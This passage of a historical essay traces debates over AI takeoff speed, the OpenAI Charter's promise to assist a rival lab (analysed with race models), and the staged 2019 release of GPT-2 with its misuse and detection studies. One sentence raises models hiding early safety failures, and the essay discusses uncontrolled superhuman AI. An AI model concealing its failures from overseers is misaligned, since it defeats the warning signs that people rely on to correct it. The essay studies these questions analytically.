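A base rate of this kind is a reason to start out skeptical of a large jump in AI, but it cannot rule one out. A rapid feedback loop also might not register as a jump, since each step would be only slightly faster than the last. Ngo added that AI differs from most other technologies because computing power, its main input, has been getting exponentially cheaper, so an insight that arrives late may have much more hardware to work with and produce a bigger jump. Designers also understand the details of neural networks less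 well than engineers understand their machines, which makes it easier to overlook something important. AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a jump near AGI convincing, but considered the question open.

### Garfinkel's assessment and the labs

In a talk later in 2018, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recommended Grace's and Christiano's writing. He said that standard stories of AI disaster involve a massive jump in the ability of a single system, and that it was not clear people should expect one. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020), he separated two claims that writers often combined: "sudden emergence", a jump to AGI from much weaker systems, and "explosive aftermath", a jump from AGI to something far more capable. He thought earlier writers had argued at length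 for the explosive aftermath but mostly took sudden emergence for granted.

In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel described what gradual emergence would mean for safety. People could follow trends and prepare institutions, although, as with climate change, they might see a problem coming and still handle it badly. They would also probably see mild versions of safety failures before catastrophic ones. This links gradual arrival to carry-over only if the early failures resemble the later ones and models do not hide them.

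Garfinkel was not satisfied with the newer arguments for AI risk either. He found some of them more plausible than the classic ones, but many rested on a couple of recent blog posts, and he would not have felt comfortable advocating millions of dollars of spending on that basis alone. Ngo thought settling the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky would change safety work little, because even Christiano's "slow" takeoff was much faster than any mainstream forecast.

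In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel wrote that "Takeoff speeds" seemed to have been quite influential among people concerned about AI risk. He also saw no clear reason why someone could not have written it in the mid-2000s. Its main arguments depend little on experiments with deep learning.

A search found no official OpenAI or DeepMind documents from 2018 that cite Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" or adopt its reasoning. In its Charter, published that April, OpenAI expected AI to affect society broadly before AGI but gave no argument for this. Christiano's essay shows that someone at OpenAI had a detailed argument for gradual arrival, but it doesn't show that the company relied on it.

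## The OpenAI Charter and its promise to assist a rival, 2018

OpenAI's founders were writing about takeoff before the company existed, and they took the possibility of a sudden one seriously. In March 2025 the company wrote that it used to regard the arrival of AGI as a single discontinuous moment. Readers can check this against the founders' essays and emails from 2015 to 2017. Many of the emails became public because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, later sued the company.

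### What the founders expected

Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, wrote *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015) several months before the company began. In it he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", because programs that improve themselves would add their own exponential growth to that of computing power, but he also thought it might be so gradual that people would barely notice. He thought human intelligence might emerge from a small number of algorithms running with a lot of computing power, but he did not know whether researchers were one algorithm away or completely off track.

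The second essay in Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts, *Machine Intelligence*, called for regulation. Altman thought the outcome of the first superhuman system would be very important, so he wanted governments to look for groups making progress and have companies periodically show what their systems could do. He described the necessary safety research as "almost entirely separate" from the work then under way on AI, which comes close to denying that work on existing systems would carry over to the safety of superhuman ones. Dario Amodei, whom Altman especially thanked for reading drafts, argued nearly the opposite a year later in *Concrete Problems*.

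Altman privately told Musk in May 2015 that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. At OpenAI's launch that December, he and Musk described a future in which many AIs keep bad actors in check, which assumes that no single system gets far ahead of the others.

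Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander criticized this plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He argued that if AI rises slowly past human level, there will be many roughly equal systems and time to adjust them, and it makes sense to worry about who controls them. If takeoff is sudden, there is little time between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody controls it, so giving everyone a copy achieves little. Openness would then mainly help the most careless developer, who could download a careful team's work and run it while that team was still testing. Alexander also doubted that an AI that was stable when it was as smart as a cow would stay stable once it was superhuman.

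OpenAI wanted to prevent a private owner of AI from overpowering everyone else, but he thought even that danger required a fast takeoff. A government that noticed someone a quarter as powerful as itself would probably act. The owner could get past that stage unnoticed only if the AI improved very quickly, and in that case OpenAI's other assumptions would fail too.

On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, sent Musk a link to the essay and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. The email archive omits the sender's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) gives it from the trial record. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered his colleagues the same day. He wrote that if takeoff was hard and safe AI was more difficult to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help anyone unscrupulous with enough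 hardware. OpenAI should therefore "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that sharing all the science was the right strategy only for the time being, to help with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup", which OpenAI (2024) quoted against him.

Sutskever was discussing the essay's scenario and did not say how likely he thought it was. His remedy depends on OpenAI recognizing that it was getting close, early enough to stop publishing. That would be easier in a gradual takeoff than in the hard one he was discussing.

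He came closer to predicting a jump in July 2017, in an email that OpenAI (2024) also published. He told Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that in as little as four years each overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, given the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He expected deep-learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years. After four years, one night of computing would equal 10,000 nights on 2017 hardware, or about 27 years. He thought researchers still lacked several key ideas and would find the algorithm after another two to four years of experiments at that scale.

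Even so, Sutskever expected the world to see some signs beforehand. He predicted that within three years AI would solve robotics, win programming contests consistently, prove a long-standing theorem and hold convincing conversations. Most of this took longer. He was also asking for money to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which gave him a reason to make the goal sound close.

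OpenAI's later account of its past views is therefore roughly fair but too simple. The founders treated a sudden jump as a real possibility and planned around it, but Altman explicitly allowed for a gradual rise, and Sutskever expected a series of impressive results before the last step.

### What the Charter promised

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Christiano's "Takeoff speeds". The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition specifies what a system can do but not how to build it, so it neither supports nor contradicts the same-methods part of the premise. It is also compatible with both gradual progress, in which systems outperform people at a tenth of valuable work, then a third, then more than half, and a jump from a tenth to nearly all of it.

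The charter's best-known passage is the assist clause. OpenAI said it was worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success" within two years as a typical trigger.

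The Charter made public a view of openness that Sutskever had held privately. It said that OpenAI still published most of its research but expected to publish less in future, for safety and security reasons, while sharing more work on safety, policy and standards.

The Charter states, without argument, that AI would have "broad societal impact before AGI". This is a weaker claim than saying AGI will arrive gradually. AI could transform translation, advertising and driving over ten years, and a new method could then raise the share of valuable work it can do from a fifth to almost all in a month. The Charter's statement would be true in that case, even though AGI had arrived suddenly.

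The clause is in tension with another Charter principle, that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. Nine months before the Charter, Sutskever had urged his colleagues to secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage" over competitors. OpenAI was promising to compete hard until AGI was close, and then to stop if another project was ahead.

### What has to be true for the clause to work

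A better-than-even chance of success within two years means that the median forecast of the rival's success is less than two years away. If the chance is the same every year, it has to be at least 29% a year, since

1 − (1 − 0.29)² ≈ 0.50

The trigger is therefore quite sensitive to errors in forecasting. Suppose a rival will build AGI at the start of 2030. If OpenAI's median forecast is always three years too late, it will not put AGI within two years until 2031, a year after the rival has built it. The clause has no effect whenever the forecast is more than two years too late. If the forecast is instead three years too early, OpenAI gives up its own work in 2025, five years before the rival succeeds.

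For the promise to help, several things have to hold:

- There is a late stage of development that outsiders can recognize as late.
- OpenAI can estimate how far its rivals have got.
- The warning comes early enough, about two years ahead in the Charter's example.
- OpenAI and the rival can agree that the rival is value-aligned and careful about safety, and on what kind of help it wants.
- Another company's staff, computers or research can still affect how things turn out.

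OpenAI expected to publish less as it approached AGI. If every leading lab does the same, outsiders will know least about a rival's progress when they most need to estimate it. The Charter did not suggest a way around this, such as inspections or private exchanges of test results.

The founders' emails show how difficult the judgments could be, since two people running OpenAI disagreed about how close DeepMind was. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" might not pass 50% in two to three years but would probably pass 10%. Sutskever answered that nobody could build human-level AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. Musk's range almost reaches the Charter's later threshold, while Sutskever's answer suggests that DeepMind was far below it.

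Agreeing on values might have been harder still. Three days later Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" and described the company's philosophy as one mind to rule the world. Hassabis had just told him that OpenAI's approach was dangerous. Both labs employed safety researchers, so each could reasonably have called itself safety-conscious. A company also has an obvious interest in deciding that a competitor does not deserve its help.

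The words "before we do" are also ambiguous. If OpenAI has a 55% chance of success within two years and its rival has 60%, the rival may be only a few weeks ahead, and it is unclear whether the promise applies. If both companies had made the promise, each might argue that the other should stop competing.

### Two invented races

Suppose a careful rival, Northlake, publishes test results every January. The tests measure the share of economically valuable work that an AI does better than people, and AGI means a share above 50%. Northlake's and OpenAI's scores have both been rising by 8 points a year, with OpenAI 8 points behind.

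In January of some year, Northlake scores 36% and OpenAI scores 28%. If both keep gaining 8 points a year, Northlake will reach 52% in two years and OpenAI will reach 44%. Northlake is now slightly more likely than not to build AGI within two years, and OpenAI is not. This meets the trigger about 21 months before Northlake reaches 50%, because (50 − 36)/8 = 1.75 years. OpenAI could spend that time testing Northlake's models or lending it computers, and Northlake could slow down for safety work without OpenAI overtaking it.

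In another version, Northlake scores 20% in January, and the same trend puts AGI almost four years away. In March its researchers privately find a much better training method, and by June they have a system that outperforms people at nearly everything. In May, someone at OpenAI might have put Northlake's chance of building AGI within two years at 10%.

| What the clause needs | Gradual race | Secret jump |
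|---|---|---|
| A visible late stage | Yes, scores approach 50% | No, scores suggest four more years |
| An estimate of the rival's progress | Possible from published tests | Correct until March, then badly wrong |
| Warning | About 21 months | None |
| Agreement on values | Difficult, but there is time to negotiate | Too late to matter before AGI |
| Help that still matters | Testing, computers, staff | Perhaps some help with the finished system |

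The clause could still work in a secret jump if Northlake told OpenAI in March. Northlake would have some reason to, since OpenAI could then stop competing and start helping. But it would be revealing its most valuable secret to a competitor, with only a general promise that OpenAI would not copy the method. Northlake would probably want a binding agreement first, and three months is a short time to write one.

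The gradual race is an easy case because the tests are accurate and everyone accepts the definition, whereas real tests can overstate how much useful work a system does. Even so, the clause can work in a gradual race but hardly ever in a secret jump, so it makes most sense for someone who expects a gradual approach to AGI.

The Charter's concern about a race "without time" for precautions does not imply that OpenAI expected progress to be gradual throughout. The concern also fits a long, visible approach followed by a very fast final stage, which is roughly what Sutskever described in 2017. It fits slow progress too, because companies can run out of time for safety if each one uses any spare month to stay ahead.

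### The promise in models of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had described this pressure mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has some capability *c* and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI is then safe with probability *s*. A team values a disaster at 0, its own safe AI at 1 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

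Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, it has to cut its own precautions to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Overtaking is worthwhile if

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore take precautions of only Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead or a bitter rivalry makes the winner less careful.

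The assist clause would reduce the risk of disaster in this model. Suppose a careful rival leads OpenAI by 0.1 and a third team by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5 throughout. While OpenAI competes, the leader can take precautions of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80%. If OpenAI stops, the third team becomes the nearest competitor, precautions rise to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the probability falls to 40%. If OpenAI's help also extends the lead to 0.5, the leader can take full precautions.

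The same reasoning supports an early complaint about OpenAI. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that a credible close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous it was alone. OpenAI had reduced Δ by entering the race. The Charter offered to restore the gap later, under conditions that OpenAI would largely judge for itself.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and capabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose precautions of 1/2. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's precautions equal its lead, which averages 1/3. The chance of disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because teams that know they are nearly tied take almost no precautions. OpenAI needs this kind of information to use the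 assist clause. Public test results would therefore be useful if companies kept such promises, but could make the race more dangerous if they didn't.

The model assumes that whoever builds the first AI decides the outcome, and it contains no weaker systems along the way, so it belongs with the sudden-takeoff view. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, writing from OpenAI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), described a more ordinary situation. Companies might all be better off if they all invested properly in safety, but each may be tempted to cut corners. Let *p* be the chance that the other company cooperates. Cooperating is worthwhile if

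*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

where *a* is the payoff if both cooperate, *b* if a company cooperates alone, *c* if it cuts corners while the other cooperates, and *d* if both cut corners. Their paper listed five ways to encourage cooperation, one for each term: increase trust, make joint caution more rewarding, reduce the cost of being cautious alone, reduce the gain from exploiting a cautious rival, and make a race to the bottom worse for everyone in it.

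With invented payoffs of *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 1, a company should cooperate if *p* is above 1/2. If *b* rises to 0.5, the threshold falls to 1/3. A promise to assist would raise *b* if rivals believed it, since a leader that slowed down for safety would risk less. The argument does not require a single winner or a recognizable last stage, so it applies more easily to gradual progress.

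### The clause since 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) over which its original nonprofit would have little control. The proposal did not mention the Charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before allowing a revised plan to go ahead in October 2025. A Delaware official counted the Charter among the most important concessions, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, advocates and a former OpenAI employee.

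The campaigners welcomed this as a renewed commitment to the assist clause, but added that OpenAI would have to put the clause in the new company's certificate of incorporation to make it legally binding, and had not done so. They also said the attorneys general required the company to "adopt" the Charter, but the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) makes the weaker demand that it "publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission" (the PBC is the public benefit corporation). This wording suggests that OpenAI should also follow the Charter, but does not specify what it would have to do for a rival or who would decide when it had to act.

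The restructuring also gave the nonprofit a financial reason not to use the clause. The nonprofit received a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the company's value grows tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says that the company's success will raise the value of this stake and let the nonprofit spend more on philanthropy. If OpenAI stopped competing, the stake would probably lose much of its value. The company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words, so it is unclear whether helping a rival would count as a safety decision.

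*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, 2026, sets out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It omits the assist clause. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This covers some cases that the clause does not, since it doesn't require a rival to be ahead or anyone to forecast AGI two years in advance. But it commits OpenAI to much less, because companies can collaborate on a problem and then go back to competing, whereas the Charter promised that OpenAI would stop competing. Altman promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he did not explain the omission or say whether the new principles replace the Charter.

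Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by" the five new principles, but it never withdrew the Charter. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) found the Charter's full text still on OpenAI's website, including the assist clause, and marked the company as compliant with its agreement to publish the document. The group found little public evidence of how OpenAI now regarded the promise. It asked the company to confirm in its first annual report that the promise still stood, and to describe any preparations for carrying it out.

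On September 9, 2026, Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. He is one of only two directors out of eleven who do not also serve on the company's own board.

Not For Private Gain also notes that Altman expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system he would call AGI. If he is right, late-stage development has already begun, and a rival would have to be very close to AGI to get there "before we do". OpenAI's public statements still favor competition. On November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, but wrote that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent power from becoming concentrated.

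## The staged release of GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019, about ten months after warning in its Charter that it would publish less, OpenAI acted on that warning for the first time. On February 14, it announced GPT-2 but declined to release it. The language model had about 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and was trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent prose, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of its attempts were reasonable on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit.

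OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model, and code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

### When the release became a staged one

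In February OpenAI quoted its Charter's forecast that it would publish less, and suggested that GPT-2 might be the "early beginnings" of the concerns behind that forecast. It admitted that it was not sure its decision was right. It did not use the term "staged release" or promise to publish the larger models, but it said it would discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, which left open the possibility of a later release. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, writes that the strategy initially looked like a policy of "partial release".

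OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it updated the February post and released the second-smallest model. The term meant releasing a family of models gradually so that people could assess them, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each stage. In August, MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance on withholding the model.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Count in early posts | How OpenAI described its approach |
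|---|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | 117 million | An experiment in responsible disclosure |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | The next step in a staged release |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | A staged release, with the full model planned in a few months |
| November 5 | 1,558 million | 1.5 billion | The last step of an "original staged release plan" |

The two columns of figures refer to the same four models, because OpenAI later revised its counts.

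OpenAI used the word "original" in its November announcement, but the February text does not fully support it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) likewise described the whole nine months as a staged process that OpenAI had adopted instead of releasing the full model in February. OpenAI's staff may have had such a sequence in mind from the start, but the rationale first appears in the public record in May.

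OpenAI reasoned that larger models generally write more reliably, so findings from a smaller one could inform the decision about the next. In May, for example, it judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest. It also thought many other groups could already train a similar model. It considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much human help this took, and what users were already doing with the smaller model.

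This is a modest form of carry-over, and it works best if the dangers rise smoothly with size. OpenAI had trained all four models before it announced any of them, so their gradual arrival was the result of its release schedule. Each model after the first had about 2.9, 2.2 and 2 times as many parameters, respectively, as the one before. Lessons from each stage could change when OpenAI published the next model, but not how it built that model.

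### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI also gave four research institutions access to the larger models or their output before the public had access. For Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested how credible people found GPT-2's news stories. They gave the models the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements, and 200 people per model each read one story and rated its credibility from 1 to 10. The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest.

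The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI took the small increase as a reason to release the full model. But propagandists can throw away the bad stories, so the average may matter less to them than the best results. Nineteen readers gave the largest model's story perfect marks, compared with 14 for the next size down, though this difference could also be due to chance.

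In an earlier test, which used samples that people had picked as more readable, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, according to OpenAI. Readers often noticed errors and excused them because the story seemed plausible. In the later survey, some suspected "fake news", but none indicated that they thought the author was not human.

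Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They trained separate copies of it further on white-supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writing, then had each copy complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary and positions of their sources, with some mistakes. For example, the white-supremacist copy briefly produced arguments for destroying Christianity, apparently because a manifesto in its training data included opposing arguments in order to rebut them. The study established that GPT-2 could produce extremist propaganda, but not that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

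The results on detection were less reassuring than they look. OpenAI built a detector that was right about 95% of the time on text from the largest model, but thought a working system might need 99.9% to 99.99%. To see why, suppose that 1% of the posts on a website come from a machine and that the detector is equally accurate on human and machine text. The share of flagged posts that really come from a machine is then

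0.01*a* / (0.01*a* + 0.99(1 − *a*))

where *a* is the accuracy. At 95% accuracy this share is only about 16%, so most of the accused authors are innocent. At 99.9% it is about 91%.

The detection experiments also tested whether a detector trained on one model's output worked on other sizes. With one method of generating text, a detector trained on the smallest model's output was right about 99% of the time on that model, but only 79% on the largest. A detector trained on the largest model's output was right 96% to 97% of the time on all four sizes. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that text from larger models would become harder to detect. OpenAI could measure the first detector's drop in accuracy because it already had the largest model. Developers with only the smallest model would have greatly overestimated how well their detector worked on larger ones.

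### What little evidence of misuse could show

OpenAI also watched public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing abuse. It found people discussing misuse, and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse and no clear sharing of malicious code. OpenAI attributed much of the interest to press coverage in February, and the interest had declined by the May release. The people discussing misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was not as immediate as OpenAI had thought.

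They were much less sure about organized criminals and governments, who do not usually plan on public forums. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. If monitoring has a chance *d* of noticing any one campaign, and *n* campaigns take place independently, the chance of noticing none of them is

(1 − *d*)^*n*

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose three groups of amateurs each have an 80% chance of being noticed. The chance that OpenAI notices none of them is 0.2³, or under 1%, so seeing nothing is good evidence that there were no such groups. If three government campaigns each have a 5% chance of being noticed, the chance of noticing none is about 86%, so seeing nothing is very weak evidence that there were no such campaigns.

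The smallest model was public for all nine months, the 774-million-parameter model for roughly the last three, and the largest for none. The record is therefore reasonable evidence that amateurs did not rush to misuse the smaller models, but weaker evidence about the largest model, and weaker still about later systems that write more reliably. It also cannot establish whether withholding the largest model prevented misuse or whether there would have been little anyway.

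### Replication

A staged release only works while nobody else publishes an equivalent model. OpenAI admitted in February that others could reproduce its results, but hoped to limit how many would do so and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

Shevlane describes several of these efforts. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. They kept the larger versions off the internet but gave them to researchers who asked by email. In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He had used about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. His model later turned out to be considerably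 worse than OpenAI's.

Leahy changed his mind after two conversations. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told him more about how people might misuse the model, which only partly persuaded him. A MIRI researcher then persuaded him immediately by arguing that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that releasing it would weaken a norm of caution that the field would need for far more powerful systems.

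In August, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, two graduate students at Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It performed slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on most tests but better than the version OpenAI had just released. The students too had free computing from Google, which wanted researchers to use its chips. In September a team at Salesforce published a slightly larger model that let users control the style of its text. Neither team consulted OpenAI's policy staff about releasing its model. Anyone who wanted a model like GPT-2 could therefore get one before November, and OpenAI gave a different reason for finishing its staged release. It said it wanted to provide a complete test case for developers of later models.

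Several companies followed OpenAI's lead, including Hugging Face and AI21. NVIDIA trained a model more than five times as large as GPT-2 and published the training code, but not the model. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that NVIDIA withheld the model to avoid bad publicity. Although OpenAI had no power over these companies, it got more cooperation than critics had predicted, but not enough to control when the public got the technology.

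### The criticisms of the time

Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt, partly because a lab that calls its model unusually dangerous is also claiming that the model is unusually good. OpenAI had also let some news outlets try a limited demonstration of the model while withholding it from nearly everyone else (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). One researcher joked that GPT-2 had become dangerous by slightly beating the previous record on a standard test. The press emphasized the supposed danger, and in November The Next Web was still running headlines such as *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

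Clark did not deny seeking attention. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an interview recorded on the day of the announcement, he compared OpenAI to a lawnmower company that opens its press campaign by admitting that its mower leaks oil. He thought journalists neglected the risks of AI and would cover them if given a way to. His colleague Amanda Askell added that OpenAI was at least being open about what it was withholding and why. This is a better answer to the charge that OpenAI was deceptive than to the charge that it sought publicity, because a company can be sincere about a risk and still benefit from the headlines.

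A second complaint was that secrecy harmed science. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, told Shevlane that the biggest danger was *not* releasing such models, because researchers would then have no defense ready when attackers built their own. The detection results support him to some extent, since defenses work better when researchers can train them on the strongest model. OpenAI responded by sharing the model with selected partners, but they could use it only for approved purposes and had to send OpenAI their papers for a safety check 30 days before submitting them. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that each agreement took much negotiation and that private sharing could disadvantage researchers with few resources.

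Critics also said that replication was too easy for the delay to matter. A professor at New York University was confident that one person with enough computing power could do it in a month or two. A close equivalent took about six months to become public, and OpenAI had claimed little more than a short delay. The students who published the equivalent relied on a large company's generosity and used $500,000 worth of computing, although they thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000.

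### What the episode meant, according to OpenAI and Brundage

In March 2025 OpenAI gave a new explanation of its caution with GPT-2 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasts two views of AGI. If AGI arrives in a single jump, the only way to prepare is to practice by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had taken this approach with GPT-2. If AGI is instead one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI now held the second view and concluded that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

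Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected within days. He asked what part of the decision had rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous, and answered, "None of it". He wrote that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that this was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He also worried that the new account was meant to make past caution look alarmist, and so set up a burden of proof under which OpenAI would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

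The 2019 texts mostly support Brundage's account of the motive. The February post gives malicious use as the reason and does not mention a jump to AGI. In it, OpenAI said it expected performance to keep improving with more computing power and data, and asked governments to track that progress. The interview on release day is stronger evidence, because Brundage gave his view on the question six years before the dispute. He criticized the idea that AI is no big deal until it suddenly becomes a huge one, and said there was growing evidence of "a more sort of gradual world".

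But he could speak only for himself and the colleagues he knew well. Ilya Sutskever, who also co-wrote the February post, had written privately in 2017 about waking up to AGI after an overnight experiment, but no public document records what he thought about GPT-2.

OpenAI's account is right in one respect, since GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal. The senior employee whom Shevlane interviewed said that withholding the model mattered both because of potential misuse and as "a symbolic thing". If publication norms did not start to change while this still seemed like a joke, he said, the field would not be ready in five years, when it would matter. His reasoning is close to OpenAI's phrase about outsized caution. But he expected rapid, accelerating progress over several years, and people can rehearse for gradual change as well as sudden change, so the evidence of rehearsal does not establish that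 anyone expected a jump.

Brundage's claim that the release foreshadowed iterative deployment fits events from May onward better than those of February, when OpenAI had announced no further stages. The resemblance is also incomplete, because iterative deployment is supposed to use lessons from one system to improve the next, and OpenAI had already finished every version of GPT-2.

His worry about the burden of proof has some basis in OpenAI's account of events, but less in the policy it then described. In the same document, OpenAI recommends acting before risks fully materialize and says it may limit some future systems to trusted users. It also calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which is a more cautious view of how well those lessons apply than the document's opening contrast suggests. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan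 that learning by deployment works best with frequent releases that each change little, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ considerably from their predecessors. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that the new view also suits the company's commercial strategy.

Altman offered a third account in April 2026, in the statement of principles that left out the Charter's promise to assist a rival. He wrote that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2 because it was not sure how the model would affect society. He called this "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but said it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. In 2025 OpenAI had presented its handling of GPT-2 as the opposite of that strategy. Altman did not mention a discontinuous view of AGI. His account fits the sequence of documents better, since OpenAI withheld the model first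 and described the stages three months later.

"Misplaced" is harder to justify from the 2019 evidence. The monitoring could have missed skilled attackers, and a precaution can be sensible even if the harm never comes. OpenAI also knew less in February than in November, and it released more as it learned more. In the same statement, Altman promises that OpenAI will err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax its constraints as evidence comes in, which is roughly how it treated GPT-2.

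## Scaling laws and predictable training loss, 2020

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it expected performance to keep improving with more computing power and data, but did not say how quickly. Eleven months later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, estimated the rate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They fitted formulas, now known as scaling laws, that relate a language model's loss to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it.

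### What the researchers measured

The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2, on text from web pages. They varied model size from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting parameters that only encode the vocabulary and word positions, and the amount of data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also varied the shape of the networks, the length of text a model could process at once and the number of examples in each training step.

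The loss *L* followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

| Quantity | Fitted law | Range (orders of magnitude) | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | *L* = (8.8 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.076 | Six | Loss × 0.84 |
| Tokens, *D* | *L* = (5.4 × 10^13 / *D*)^0.095 | Just over two | Loss × 0.80 |
| Computing power, *C*, used efficiently | *L* = (3.1 × 10^8 / *C*)^0.050 | Eight | Loss × 0.89 |

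The unit for *C* is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for a day.

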